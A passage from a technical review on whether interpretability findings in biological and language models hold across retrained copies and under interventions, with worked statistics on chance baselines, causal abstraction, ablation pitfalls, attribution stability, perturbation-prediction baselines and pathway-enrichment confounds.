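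The residual stream appeared more stable than the heads, which would explain how copies with different heads give similar outputs. But Bali and colleagues measured the residual stream's stability with centred kernel alignment, which compares how two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Its scores aren't directly comparable with the cosine similarity of two attention tables.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes a similar contrast between coarse and fine structure. Across four copies of a small language model, maps of how the model's parts respond to different text patterns had nearly the same overall shape. The details differed, and the researchers did not investigate why.

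### When two units count as the same

Every claim of stability depends on a rule for deciding whether a unit has reappeared. The usual rules differ by type of unit, and some work only while the original network stays fixed.

| Unit | What counts as a match | What changes if the biological model is new |
|---|---|---|
| Genes and pathways | A high rank correlation between two sets of importance scores, or a large overlap between the top *k* entries | Nothing: both copies use the same names |
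| Motifs | Similar letter frequencies at each position, once one pattern has slid along the other to the best alignment | Nothing: both copies read the same letters |
| Attention heads | Similar attention weights on the same inputs | Head numbers lose their meaning, so each head needs a search for its best partner |
| Sparse features | A high cosine similarity between their directions | Directions are no longer comparable, so researchers correlate the features' strengths on the same inputs |
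| Subspaces | Small principal angles | The two activation spaces need aligning first |
| Circuits | Overlap in components and connections, or equal function | Components need matching first, unless the comparison is of function alone |

The cosine between two sparse features' directions is a meaningful comparison when both autoencoders were trained on the same network, because they share the same dimensions. Two retrained copies of a network can make identical predictions while storing the same information in a different order. Dimension 17 of one copy's activations then has no special relation to dimension 17 of the other's, and the cosine between directions from the two copies is meaningless.

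Researchers pair features from those autoencoders in one of two ways. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each original feature its closest partner, even if several originals share that partner. The choice matters when a new dictionary merges several old features into one. Gerasimov and colleagues found that it made little difference in GPT-2, where the features matched under the two rules overlapped by 98%.

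They called a pair a match if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7. The reappearance rate of feature *i* is then

rᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ 1[maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7]

where *N* is the number of retrainings, eᵢ is the direction of the original feature, and eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the direction of feature *j* in retraining *k*. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of retrainings that contain a match. In the main GPT-2 experiment, the average rate was about 0.75. The same formula works for a motif or a head if the researcher replaces the cosine condition with another matching rule.

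A threshold of 0.7 is fairly lenient, since two directions at that similarity are about 46 degrees apart. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it, the share of stable features fell for every type of autoencoder they tested, but their ranking stayed the same. Comparisons between types at the same threshold are therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

Principal angles apply the same idea to whole subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. If the columns of A form an orthonormal basis for one subspace and the columns of B form one for the other, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of AᵀB. When all the cosines are near 1, the subspaces nearly coincide.

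Circuits allow the widest range of criteria for what counts as the same result. Node overlap is the number of components that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either, and edge overlap does the same for connections. Two circuits that share no components could still have equal function if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs and respond alike to corresponding interventions. Equal function is an easier criterion to meet than overlap, particularly if the test covers few inputs.

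### Agreement expected by chance

Two analyses can select some of the same units by chance. If each picks *k* items from *n* at random, they share *k*²/*n* on average. Two random lists of 100 genes out of 2,000 share an average of 5 genes, or 5%, while two random lists of 5 pathways out of 10 share an average of 2.5, or 50%. An overlap of 50% would therefore be strong evidence of stability for the genes but no evidence for the pathways.

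A correction in the style of Cohen's kappa puts such results on a common scale:

corrected stability = (observed − chance) / (maximum − chance)

The chance-corrected overlap is 0 at the chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. If two runs share 3 pathways out of 5, and chance alone would give 2.5, the score is (3 − 2.5) / (5 − 2.5) = 0.2. If they share 24 genes out of 100, and chance would give 5, the score is (24 − 5) / (100 − 5), which is also 0.2. The pathways looked far more stable than the genes in the raw figures, which were 60% and 24%.

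The correction also helps interpret the Basenji2 result. All five copies agreed on the direction for 45% of variants, whereas five copies guessing at random would do so for about 6%. The corrected score is about 0.41, so although the copies often disagree, they have learned something in common about these variants. *Uncovering tissue-specific binding features from differential deep learning* used a score with this correction built in. The study trained ten copies of a DNA model, had each one mark a 25-letter feature in 1,000 regions, and compared the marks on a scale from 0 for random features to 1 for identical ones.

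For sparse features, the simplest baseline is a random direction. The smallest ESM-2 has 320 dimensions and 10,240 dictionary features. In 320 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√320, or about 0.056, and the highest of 10,240 such cosines is about 0.2. A threshold of 0.7 is more than twelve standard deviations from zero, so random directions essentially never pass it.

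That baseline may be too easy to beat, because real features don't spread evenly over all dimensions. Suppose a dictionary places 1,000 features in the same ten dimensions. A random direction within those ten would have about eight matches at 0.7. As a more realistic control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well, so those scores alone wouldn't have shown that the network was untrained.

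A match rate is hard to interpret as a measure of feature stability unless the dictionary size is known. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match across seeds in dictionaries of 512, but only 54.5% did in dictionaries of 32,768, even though a larger dictionary offers more candidates for a chance match. The largest dictionaries also allowed twice as many active features per input, which may account for some of the drop. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match rate of 93.3% for a dictionary of 15 features.

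Comparisons between subspaces need their own chance baseline. If a subspace covers a fraction *s* of all dimensions, the squared cosines of its principal angles with a random subspace of equal or smaller dimension average *s*. This baseline is 0.03 for 10 dimensions out of 320, but 0.6 for a subspace that covers 60% of the dimensions, so large subspaces will look reproducible even when they share no structure.

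Comparing results with random lists and directions is only a minimal test. Two copies of Geneformer might both rank highly expressed genes at the top regardless of the question, so a researcher could draw the comparison lists from genes with expression levels similar to those of the top-ranked genes.

### The number of retrainings

A perfect record over a few retrainings is weaker evidence than it seems. If a unit's true reappearance rate is *p* and the retrainings are independent, it reappears in all *N* of them with probability pᴺ. The 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

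p = 0.05^(1/N)

If a unit reappears in every retraining, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its reappearance rate is 0.55 for 5 retrainings, 0.74 for 10 and 0.86 for 20. To support a rate of at least 0.95, a unit would have to reappear in 59 retrainings out of 59.

One copy has to serve as the original, so five copies provide only four retrainings. A unit present in all five copies of ESM-1v would have a lower bound of 0.47 on its reappearance rate, and one present in all four copies of Borzoi would have a lower bound of 0.37. Counting all ten pairs of the five copies doesn't help, because the pairs share copies and so aren't independent. A unit that never reappears in four retrainings could still have a true reappearance rate as high as 0.53.

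Searching many units at once also makes some look stable by chance. Suppose each of the 16,384 features in a dictionary has a 0.5 chance of reappearing in any one retraining. About 1,024 of them would then reappear in all of four retrainings and look stable. With so few retrainings, the average rate over all features is more reliable than a judgment about any one of them. The 95 retrainings of Gerasimov and colleagues are enough to classify individual features, because reappearing in all 95 implies a rate of at least 0.97.

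That many training runs are feasible for sparse autoencoders and small networks but not for the largest biological models. Researchers could instead retrain a small version many times and use it as a guide to the large one. Van der Wal and colleagues offer some support for this, since the linguistic information in their models developed along similar paths at every size. But Bali and colleagues found that attention heads became less stable as models grew deeper, so a head that reappears in every copy of a six-layer ESM-2 might not have a stable counterpart in a 33-layer version.

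## Survival under intervention: what a change inside the model can show

A unit can reappear in every retrained copy of a network without affecting any of its predictions. For example, five copies of Geneformer might all contain a direction that tracks how many genes a cell expresses, even if no later layer uses it. To find out whether the network depends on a unit, researchers have to change something and run the network again, and what they can conclude depends on what they change.

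### From editing the input to exchanging a variable

The simplest intervention is to edit the input. Researchers delete a gene from Geneformer's input list, or mutate a base in AlphaGenome's input DNA, and compare the predictions before and after. A difference shows that the output depends on that gene or base in that context. It doesn't show which part of the network is responsible, because the edit can alter activations at every layer. The edit may also have unintended effects. Deleting a gene from Geneformer's ranked list moves every gene below it up one place, and a mutation that breaks one binding site can create another.

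Ablation changes the network itself, usually by setting a component's output to zero or to its average. If the prediction gets worse, the network depends on the component for that input, but the component may be permissive, doing the same thing on every input.

Activation patching tests only the differences between two inputs. If an activation from a sequence with a MYB site raises AlphaGenome's prediction when patched into its run on a sequence without one, the activation carries some difference that affects the prediction, which may or may not be the site itself.

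Steering adds a chosen direction *v* to an activation *h*, with a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

If this change moves the output more than changes of the same length in random directions do, later layers respond to *v*. They may never respond to it in normal use, because ordinary inputs might not move the activation along *v*, or might not move it nearly as far.

In an interchange intervention, the researcher proposes an algorithm with named variables and matches each one to a part of the network. They then set a variable to the value it has on another input, in both the algorithm and the network, and check whether the outputs agree. Unlike ablation, this test can support a claim about what that part of the network does, if the outputs agree over many pairs of inputs. Agreement doesn't show that the proposed algorithm is the only one that fits.

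### A two-variable example

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on its variables have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that has four inputs, each 0 or 1. The question is whether the first pair and the second pair have the same relation, "equal" or "different". The proposed algorithm has two inner variables:

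- B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if the last two inputs are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- The answer is 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise.

Their small network has two hidden units for the first pair, which compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero exactly when the inputs are equal, so together they are the proposed counterpart of B₁. Two similar units correspond to B₂.

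Suppose the base input is 1, 1, 0, 0. The two values in each pair are equal, so the answer is 1. In a second input, 1, 0, 0, 0, the values in the first pair differ, so B₁ is 0. Setting B₁ to 0 while the algorithm runs on the base input changes its answer to 0. In the network, the two units for the first pair have the values (0, 0) on the base input and (1, 0) on the second. Copying (1, 0) into those units while the network runs on the base input also changes its answer to 0, as the algorithm predicts.

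Suppose another network computes B₁ but also computes the final answer D directly from all four inputs, and outputs D. It solves the task equally well, but copying in a new value of B₁ has no effect on its output, so the algorithm fails the test on this network.

Interchange accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree:

accuracy = (1/N) Σₙ 1[network(xₙ, V ← sₙ) = algorithm(xₙ, V ← sₙ)]

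Here xₙ is a base input, sₙ is the input that supplies the new value, and V is the exchanged variable. The score needs to be compared with chance. If each pair is equal half the time, exchanging B₁ changes the algorithm's answer in only half of the tests, so a part with no effect on the output would score 50%. Reporting accuracy only for tests in which the answer should change avoids crediting such a part.

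Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own group of units. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on a version of this task, no grouping of hidden units matched the algorithm, but rotating the hidden layer revealed the match. Researchers therefore learn an alignment map, a reversible function that expresses an activation in new coordinates. They exchange some of those coordinates and convert the result back.

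### Matching almost any algorithm

If the alignment map can be any reversible function, the test becomes almost impossible to fail. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The possible inputs must be countable. Every layer must preserve all information about the input and be able to produce every output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and it must solve the task. Because each layer preserves all the input information, a flexible enough map can compute the answer the algorithm would give and return an activation that produces it.

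Such a map can succeed on the network that copies D. Because D is 1 exactly when B₁ = B₂, a researcher can recover B₂ from B₁ and D, and so can relabel the pair (B₁, D) as (B₁, B₂) without losing information. On the base input both pairs are equal, so the relabelled values are (1, 1). Exchanging B₁ gives (0, 1). Converting back sets D to 0, because 0 and 1 differ, and the output copies it. The algorithm now passes, but only because converting back through the map put the new answer into D.

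Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. On the equality task, a nonlinear map reached over 80% interchange accuracy in a network with random weights. They then used a language task in which two people are introduced, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Their maps reached up to 100% accuracy on untrained Pythia models, and they also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task.

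One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model tested, accuracy under a linear map roughly followed the model's own progress on the task, while accuracy under an eight-layer nonlinear map was near perfect throughout training. But a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so it may also have learned part of the task. There is also evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, which a linear map could miss.

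Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even rotations can exploit a neuron with no causal role. For example, suppose neuron 1 is −1 in muscle cells and +1 in liver cells but has no effect on the output, while neuron 2 drives the output but stays at 0 in both tissues. A researcher patches from a liver cell into a muscle cell along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The muscle activation (−1, 0) becomes (0, 1), and the output changes because neuron 2 has changed. The direction appears to carry tissue type to the output, although neither neuron does so in normal use.

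Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but respond that a network can implement an algorithm without the algorithm explaining it well. Researchers usually want to predict what a network will do on new inputs or after further training, and a contrived map is unlikely to help. The language task provides some support for this. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned map did poorly in testing. Their maps had generalised well to unseen sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set wasn't enough to expose the problem.

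The reply seems right, and it makes the choice of test inputs crucial. For a protein model, a researcher could fit the map on some protein families and test it on others, because a random split would put closely related proteins in both sets. The researcher could also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network to see how much of the accuracy comes from the map alone.

### States the network never enters

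In the two-neuron example, patching moved neuron 2 to a value it has in neither tissue. Ablation often does the same. Suppose a head's output is 4 in muscle cells and 6 in liver cells. Setting it to zero removes the difference between the tissues, but also a constant that later layers may rely on. Without that constant, the prediction could become much less accurate even if the difference had no effect on it.

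Setting the head's output to its average of 5 preserves most of the constant, but the head doesn't output 5 for either tissue. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) points out that a well-known study of GPT-2 also replaced outputs with averages, and so used activations that no input produces. Patching in the value from a real liver cell avoids this problem, although a liver value inside an otherwise muscle-like state is also unusual.

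A network's behavior in an artificial state created by an intervention is still a fact about the network, and may help someone steer a model towards new proteins, but it is weaker evidence about how the network makes ordinary predictions. If zeroing, averaging and patching all give similar results, the finding is less likely to depend on one artificial state. Researchers who steer a model can also compare the steering strength α with the range of values along that direction on natural inputs.

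### Redundant parts

Removing a part can leave the output unchanged because another part does the same job. For example, if the output is the maximum of two features, *a* and *b*, which both equal 1, then removing either one by setting it to 0 leaves the output at 1. Removing both lowers the output to 0. A researcher who tests one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters.

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution when the features are added one at a time, in every possible order. Here the first feature added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

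The Shapley value doesn't reveal how the features work together, however. That information is in their interaction:

interaction = Y(a and b) − Y(a only) − Y(b only) + Y(neither)

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) applies this formula to a function with a known interaction term and recovers the term exactly. Three simple functions of *a* and *b* have the same Shapley values but different interactions:

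| Output | Loss from removing one | Loss from removing both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of *a* and *b* | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Average of *a* and *b* | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Minimum of *a* and *b* | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | +1 |

The interaction distinguishes the maximum, where either feature is enough, from the minimum, where the output requires both features and removing each in turn counts the same effect twice.

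For larger groups, *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) describes the Shapley value as a sum of all the interaction terms that involve a feature, dividing each term by the number of features it contains. Removing a feature from the complete network subtracts the same terms without dividing them, so the two measures agree when there are no interactions. Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical, since Geneformer's 324 attention heads have more than 10⁹⁷ possible combinations. Researchers can instead sample some of the combinations, or remove groups of parts that they suspect do the same job.

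Redundancy of this kind occurs in trained networks. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied the smallest version of GPT-2 on the task of naming a recipient, scoring it by how strongly it preferred the right name to the wrong one. Removing one backup head lowered the score by 0.05 when the main heads that copy the name were intact, and by 0.31 after those heads had been removed. But three other heads that earlier researchers had labelled as backups had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were present, so a head with a similar function won't necessarily take over from another.

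### Effects that do not add up

Interactions also affect patching, because its result depends on which input the rest of the network receives. Write Y(rest, part) for the output, with *c* for a normal input and *k* for a corrupted one. Researchers can corrupt one part of a normal run, called noising, or restore one part of a corrupted run, called denoising:

noising effect = Y(c, c) − Y(c, k)

denoising effect = Y(k, c) − Y(k, k)

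The difference between a part's denoising and noising effects is the interaction between the part and everything that bypasses it. For one of GPT-2's main name-copying heads, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured a denoising effect of 2.58, which ranked first among 144 heads, and a noising effect of 0.29, which ranked twelfth. But denoising showed almost no effect for heads that detect the repeated name, because their output only helps when other heads also receive the normal input.

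The disagreement is smaller when the two inputs are similar. Across GPT-2's heads, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. The correlation was 0.51 when the corrupted prompt no longer repeated a name, and 0.15 for the same comparison in a larger GPT-2. Two DNA sequences that differ by one base may therefore give more consistent results than a liver cell and a muscle cell. But very similar inputs can leave part of the mechanism undetected. When the corrupted prompt swapped the names, it still contained a repeated name, and noising missed several of the heads that handle repetition.

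Removing more of a network can even do less damage. Removing the 26 heads in the published circuit for this task lowered GPT-2's score by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact but push towards the wrong name when it is missing. A large drop after removing a circuit can therefore come partly from the heads that remain.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) found that effects are often not additive in single-cell models either. It compared the total effect of an intervention with the sum of the effects of separate components, allowing for measurement noise. In 10 of 16 comparisons across three tissues, the gap was larger than noise could explain. The median lower bound on the gap was 0.725 of the total effect. By comparison,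 the gap would equal the total effect in the maximum and minimum examples and would be zero for the average.

That is large, but 16 comparisons are few, and dividing by a small total effect can make a modest gap look big. A gap also doesn't prove that a ranking is wrong, since interactions might shrink every component's effect by the same proportion. In a simulation with known answers, Shapley estimates correlated at 0.79 with the true ranking, compared with 0.41 for single-component estimates. Kendiukhov notes that the simulation had his theoretical assumptions built in, so it is a check on consistency. Reporting the gap takes only one extra run, in which all the components change together.

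### Interventions downstream of the measurement

An ablation can also appear harmless because it happens too late to affect what the researcher measures. Kendiukhov tested whether Geneformer's attention weights predict which genes respond when a laboratory silences another gene. The weights in layer 13 scored 0.704, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing every attention head in layer 14 left the score at exactly 0.704, as did removing the feed-forward block of layer 15 or the feed-forward blocks of layers 13 to 15 together.

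Kendiukhov treats these results as evidence that the predictive information is spread redundantly through the network. But if the score in the ablation runs also came from the attention weights in layer 13, as the identical baseline suggests, the ablations couldn't have changed it, because a transformer computes those weights before it reaches the feed-forward block of the same layer or anything in layer 14. He did confirm that the ablations altered the network's internal states, but those changes would have come after the weights were computed.

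If ablating a component doesn't change the score even in its last digit, the result is suspect. To check it, the researcher can replace the component's output with large random numbers and measure again. If the score still doesn't change at all, it probably doesn't depend on that component, and the ablation provides no evidence about redundancy.

### From the model to the cell

A separate experiment is needed to show that a cause in the model is also a cause in the cell, and the right experiment depends on the unit of explanation. A CRISPR screen silences or activates chosen genes in many cells and measures the response, so it can test explanations based on genes. A mutational scan measures how well many variants of a protein work, which suits claims about particular residues. A reporter assay tests a DNA motif by placing the sequence beside a gene whose activity is easy to measure.

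A cause in the model may fail such a test. Kendiukhov compared intervention effects in scGPT with four CRISPR datasets. They agreed best with one screen's measurements at 13 days, with a correlation of 0.27, or 0.20 after he adjusted for confounders. At 7 days the correlation was 0.11, which could easily be chance. In T cells it was −0.33, but the adjustment brought it close to zero. Only the adjusted 13-day result remained statistically significant after he corrected for the number of tests.

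A model can be right about the cell and still disagree with a screen. The screen may silence a gene only partly or measure the response at the wrong time, and cells can compensate for a lost gene much as networks compensate for a lost head. Agreement can also mislead, because a confounder such as average expression could shape both the effect in the model and the response in the cell. Hu and colleagues advise separating rival explanations. A researcher could do this by choosing two genes with similar expression and variability, only one of which affects a target gene's prediction in scGPT, and silencing each in cells. If the target responds equally to both, the model's distinction between the two genes probably doesn't hold in the cell.

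## Genes and pathways

Genes and pathways keep the same names in every retrained copy of a network, so researchers don't have to work out which ones correspond. But their scores can still change between copies, and a score can stay the same for reasons unrelated to the tissue or disease under study.

### Attribution scores

An attribution score estimates how much a gene contributed to one prediction. Suppose a network reads the expression of every gene in a tissue sample and classifies the sample as liver. A simple method has three steps:

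1. Run the network on the sample and record its score for "liver".
2. Work backwards through the layers to find each gene's gradient, which is how fast the liver score would change if that gene's expression rose slightly.
3. Multiply each gradient by the gene's expression and rank the genes by the result.

Gradients can miss genes that matter. Suppose the liver score is min(1, *a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the expression levels of two genes and both equal 1. The score is at its ceiling, so both gradients are zero.

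Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, compares the sample *x* with a reference *r*, such as a sample with no expression at all. It follows a straight line from *r* to *x* and averages the gradient along the way:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + t(x − r))/∂xᵢ dt

In the example, the liver score rises along the first half of the line and then stays flat, so each gene receives 1/2. The gene scores add up to the difference between the two outputs, f(x) − f(r). DeepLIFT reaches a similar result faster by tracing differences from the reference back through each layer. A common version of SHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over several references to approximate Shapley values.

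The reference determines what the scores explain. With an empty reference, they explain why the network predicts "liver" rather than whatever it would predict if no genes were expressed. With an average over many tissues as the reference, they explain what distinguishes this sample from a typical one. Two researchers could correctly apply the same method to the same network and identify different genes because they chose different references.

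### Repeating the scores

In *Assessment and Optimization of Explainable Machine Learning Models Applied to Transcriptomic Data*, Zhao, Shao and Asmann (2022) tested eight attribution methods on networks that recognise 82 normal and cancerous tissues and cell types. Using 27,417 samples, they trained multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and convolutional networks, which treat the list of genes as a picture. Median accuracy was above 97% for both.

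They applied each method five times to the same network, then to five networks with comparable accuracy. For each pair of runs, they calculated the rank correlation across all genes and the overlap between the top 100. Both were low for most methods, even within a single network. Agreement was lower still between different convolutional networks, but between different perceptrons it was about the same as within one. The five networks differed slightly in hyperparameters (settings such as layer size) as well as in random seed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed.

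A gradient is a fixed calculation, so repeated runs on one network should have agreed. Something else must have varied between runs, perhaps the randomly generated references or units that the software switched off at random. That part of the instability comes from the calculation and is easy to remove. Averaging repeated runs on one network improved nearly every method, with little further gain after about 20 repeats for convolutional networks and 40 for perceptrons. SmoothGrad's added noise usually reduced agreement between networks, although the method had given more stable maps of heart recordings.

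Averaging the scores of several networks helped most. For most methods on perceptrons, the rank correlation between averaged results then exceeded 0.9, and the top 100 lists overlapped by more than 90%. Some improvement of this kind is a mathematical certainty. If the scores of two single networks have a correlation of *r*, and each network departs from the shared pattern independently, two averages of *m* networks each have a correlation of

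R = m·r / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

If gene scores from any two networks correlate at *r* = 0.3, the average scores from two separate sets of 20 networks would correlate at about 0.9. Averaging preserves whatever the networks have in common, which could be liver biology or a tendency to give highly expressed genes large scores. In liver samples, nearly half of the top 100 genes that one group of methods identified using averaged perceptrons were also among the 100 most highly expressed. This overlap may reflect liver biology, since the liver makes some of its characteristic proteins in huge amounts, and Zhao and colleagues found that this group's genes were often specific to their tissue. But ranking genes by expression alone would have found many of the same ones.

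Averaging across convolutional networks produced top genes that did not overlap with those from the individual networks or from perceptrons. An averaged list can therefore be highly reproducible without describing how any one network made its predictions. It might help someone look for marker genes, but it wouldn't explain why a particular network misclassified a patient's sample.

### Deleting genes from the input

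In-silico deletion is the standard way to ask Geneformer which genes matter for a cell's state:

1. Take a real cell, list its genes by relative activity, and run Geneformer on the list.
2. Average the activations across genes to get an embedding, a single vector that represents the cell.
3. Remove one gene from the list and compute the embedding again.
4. Measure the shift between the two embeddings, usually from the cosine similarity between them. If the question is about disease, measure instead whether the embedding moved towards those of healthy cells.
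5. Repeat for many cells and rank the genes by their average shift.

Other models allow a more direct readout, because a researcher can set one gene's expression to zero and see the predicted expression of the other genes.

The shift in an embedding has no biological unit, so interpreting it requires a comparison. Deleting a gene from Geneformer's ranked list also shifts every gene below it, so deleting one near the top changes more of the input than deleting one near the bottom. A fair comparison is with deleting other genes of similar rank in the same cells. A gene that the cell doesn't express isn't on the list, so this method can't assess the effect of its absence.

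Researchers choosing drug targets also need the model to respond to gene perturbations much as a cell does, and they can test this against experiments that perturbed those genes.

### Perturbation predictions and simple baselines

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) is the most prominent test of this kind. It compares seven deep learning models with methods simple enough to write on one line. Five of the models (scGPT, scFoundation, Geneformer, scBERT and UCE) are foundation models, which learn from large general collections of cells before researchers adapt them to a task. The other two, GEARS and CPA, were designed to predict the effects of perturbations.

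The first task used an experiment that had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a leukaemia cell line. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. One baseline predicted no change from untreated cells. The additive baseline predicted the effect of activating genes A and B together as

ŷ = y(A) + y(B) − y(control)

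where each *y* is a list of average expression values on a logarithmic scale. If activating A raises some other gene by 1 and activating B raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.5. It uses no data on pairs. Every deep learning model had a substantially larger error than this baseline.

The additive baseline can't predict interactions, in which a gene pair has a larger or smaller effect than the sum of the two genes' individual effects, so a network should have an advantage there. The data contained 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. None of the models identified them better than the no-change baseline did. That baseline has some success because predicting no change amounts to predicting that the two effects dampen each other, which is the most common kind of interaction. The models rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce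 each other, and correct predictions of this kind were even rarer.

The second task was to predict the effect of silencing a gene that the model had not seen silenced. Here the main baseline was a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

*Y* holds the expression of each measured gene under each perturbation. Each row of *G* describes a measured gene with ten numbers, and each row of *P* does the same for a silenced gene. *W* links the two, and *b* holds each measured gene's average expression across the training perturbations. An even simpler baseline predicted *b* for every perturbation. None of the deep learning models consistently beat either baseline.

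Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also used the gene descriptions learned by scGPT and scFoundation as *G*. The resulting linear models beat the average, so the descriptions contain something useful, but the models didn't consistently beat a linear model built from the training data alone. Taking *P* from a perturbation experiment in another cell line gave the best results, so earlier perturbation data were more useful for predicting perturbations than representations learned from millions of undisturbed cells.

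The result is less conclusive for Geneformer than for scGPT. Geneformer was not designed to predict expression, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had to add a linear step that converts its embeddings into expression values. A failure could come from that step. The benchmark also used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, which Geneformer's developers had excluded from its training data.

*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also found that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep learning methods. *Systema*, a 2025 framework for evaluating predicted perturbation effects, found across ten datasets that averages over perturbed cells did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT. These averages can score well without any information about which gene was targeted because they capture effects that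 many perturbations share, such as a general stress response.

Researchers have mainly responded by questioning the metrics. Li, You and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 metrics in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*. In most datasets, predicted and measured expression correlated above 0.95, largely because perturbed cells resemble untreated ones. Scoring the change from untreated cells gave different results, which were better for perturbations with large effects. PerturbNet, which isn't a foundation model, was best at identifying which genes respond to new perturbations and to combinations. No method transferred consistently to new cell types.

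Li and colleagues also found that foundation models produced too little variation after fine-tuning, and that scGPT's predictions moved closer to the population average the longer it trained. This is a serious problem for in-silico deletion, because if a model predicts nearly the same response whichever gene is missing, the ranking depends on small differences that could easily be noise. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that foundation models do better on some metrics in newer benchmarks, and concludes that "the jury is still out". For now, it seems reasonable to treat deletion rankings as descriptions of a model, and as evidence about cells only where the same model beats an average-response baseline on similar cells.

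### Naming pathways after training

A list of 100 genes is hard to interpret, so researchers often ask which pathways it represents. Enrichment analysis counts how many genes on the list belong to a pathway and calculates how often a random list would contain at least as many. If a pathway contains *K* of *N* genes and the list has *n*, the expected overlap is *nK*/*N*, and the chance of an overlap of *k* or more is

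P = Σ C(K, j) · C(N − K, n − j) / C(N, n), summed over j ≥ k

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Researchers use the same test to label sparse features and other units that don't come with names.

Explaining a network by pathways instead of genes does not always make the explanation more consistent between training runs. It could help when two genes in the same pathway carry the same information, because runs that relied on different genes would still lead to the same pathway. Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*. They trained networks to distinguish infected from uninfected lung cells by their proteins, lipids and metabolites, and ranked these molecules with SHAP. All the networks classified the held-out samples perfectly, but a molecule near the top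 in one run could fall below the median in another. When they mapped the rankings to terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of biological processes and functions, the runs tended to disagree about the top ten terms too.

Moving from molecules to processes therefore didn't restore stability. The dataset had only 60 samples and about 2,500 molecules, and the task was easy enough that a classifier could solve it using many different sets of molecules. A random forest (a simpler kind of classifier) trained only on the top 10% of molecules from a run was still almost perfect. A larger dataset or a harder task might leave fewer equivalent solutions. The runs differed in layer sizes as well as starting weights, so changing only the seed may cause less disagreement.

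A pathway label can also be stable and wrong. Suppose a model takes 20,000 genes as input, a metabolic pathway contains 200 of them, and 8 of those 200 appear among the model's 100 top-ranked genes. The expected overlap is 1, and a random list of 100 genes would reach 8 only about once in 100,000 tries. But suppose all 100 top-ranked genes are among the 2,000 most highly expressed in the tissue, as are 150 of the pathway's genes. A random list of 100 drawn from those 2,000 would contain 7.5 of the pathway's genes on average, and 8 or more almost half the time, so expression level alone could explain the apparently strong evidence for the pathway.

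Other properties of genes can have the same effect:

| Confound | How it produces a misleading label | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Expression level | Highly expressed genes receive large scores and are concentrated in certain pathways | Draw the random lists from genes with similar expression |
| Annotation density | Well-studied genes belong to many pathways, so a list that contains them matches many labels | Match genes by their number of annotations, or remove the most annotated ones and test again |
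| Gene degree | Genes with many recorded interactions connect to more of a biological network | Randomise the connections while keeping each gene's number of connections |
| Pathway size | Two or three genes can make a tiny pathway look significant, while a very broad one says little | Compare with random gene sets of the same size, and report the overlap as well as the probability |

These controls can also remove real biology. Researchers may have studied *TP53* heavily because it matters in many cancers, in which case matching by annotations would partly correct for its importance. Reporting the result with and without each control shows how much the label depends on that control.

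### Building pathways into the network

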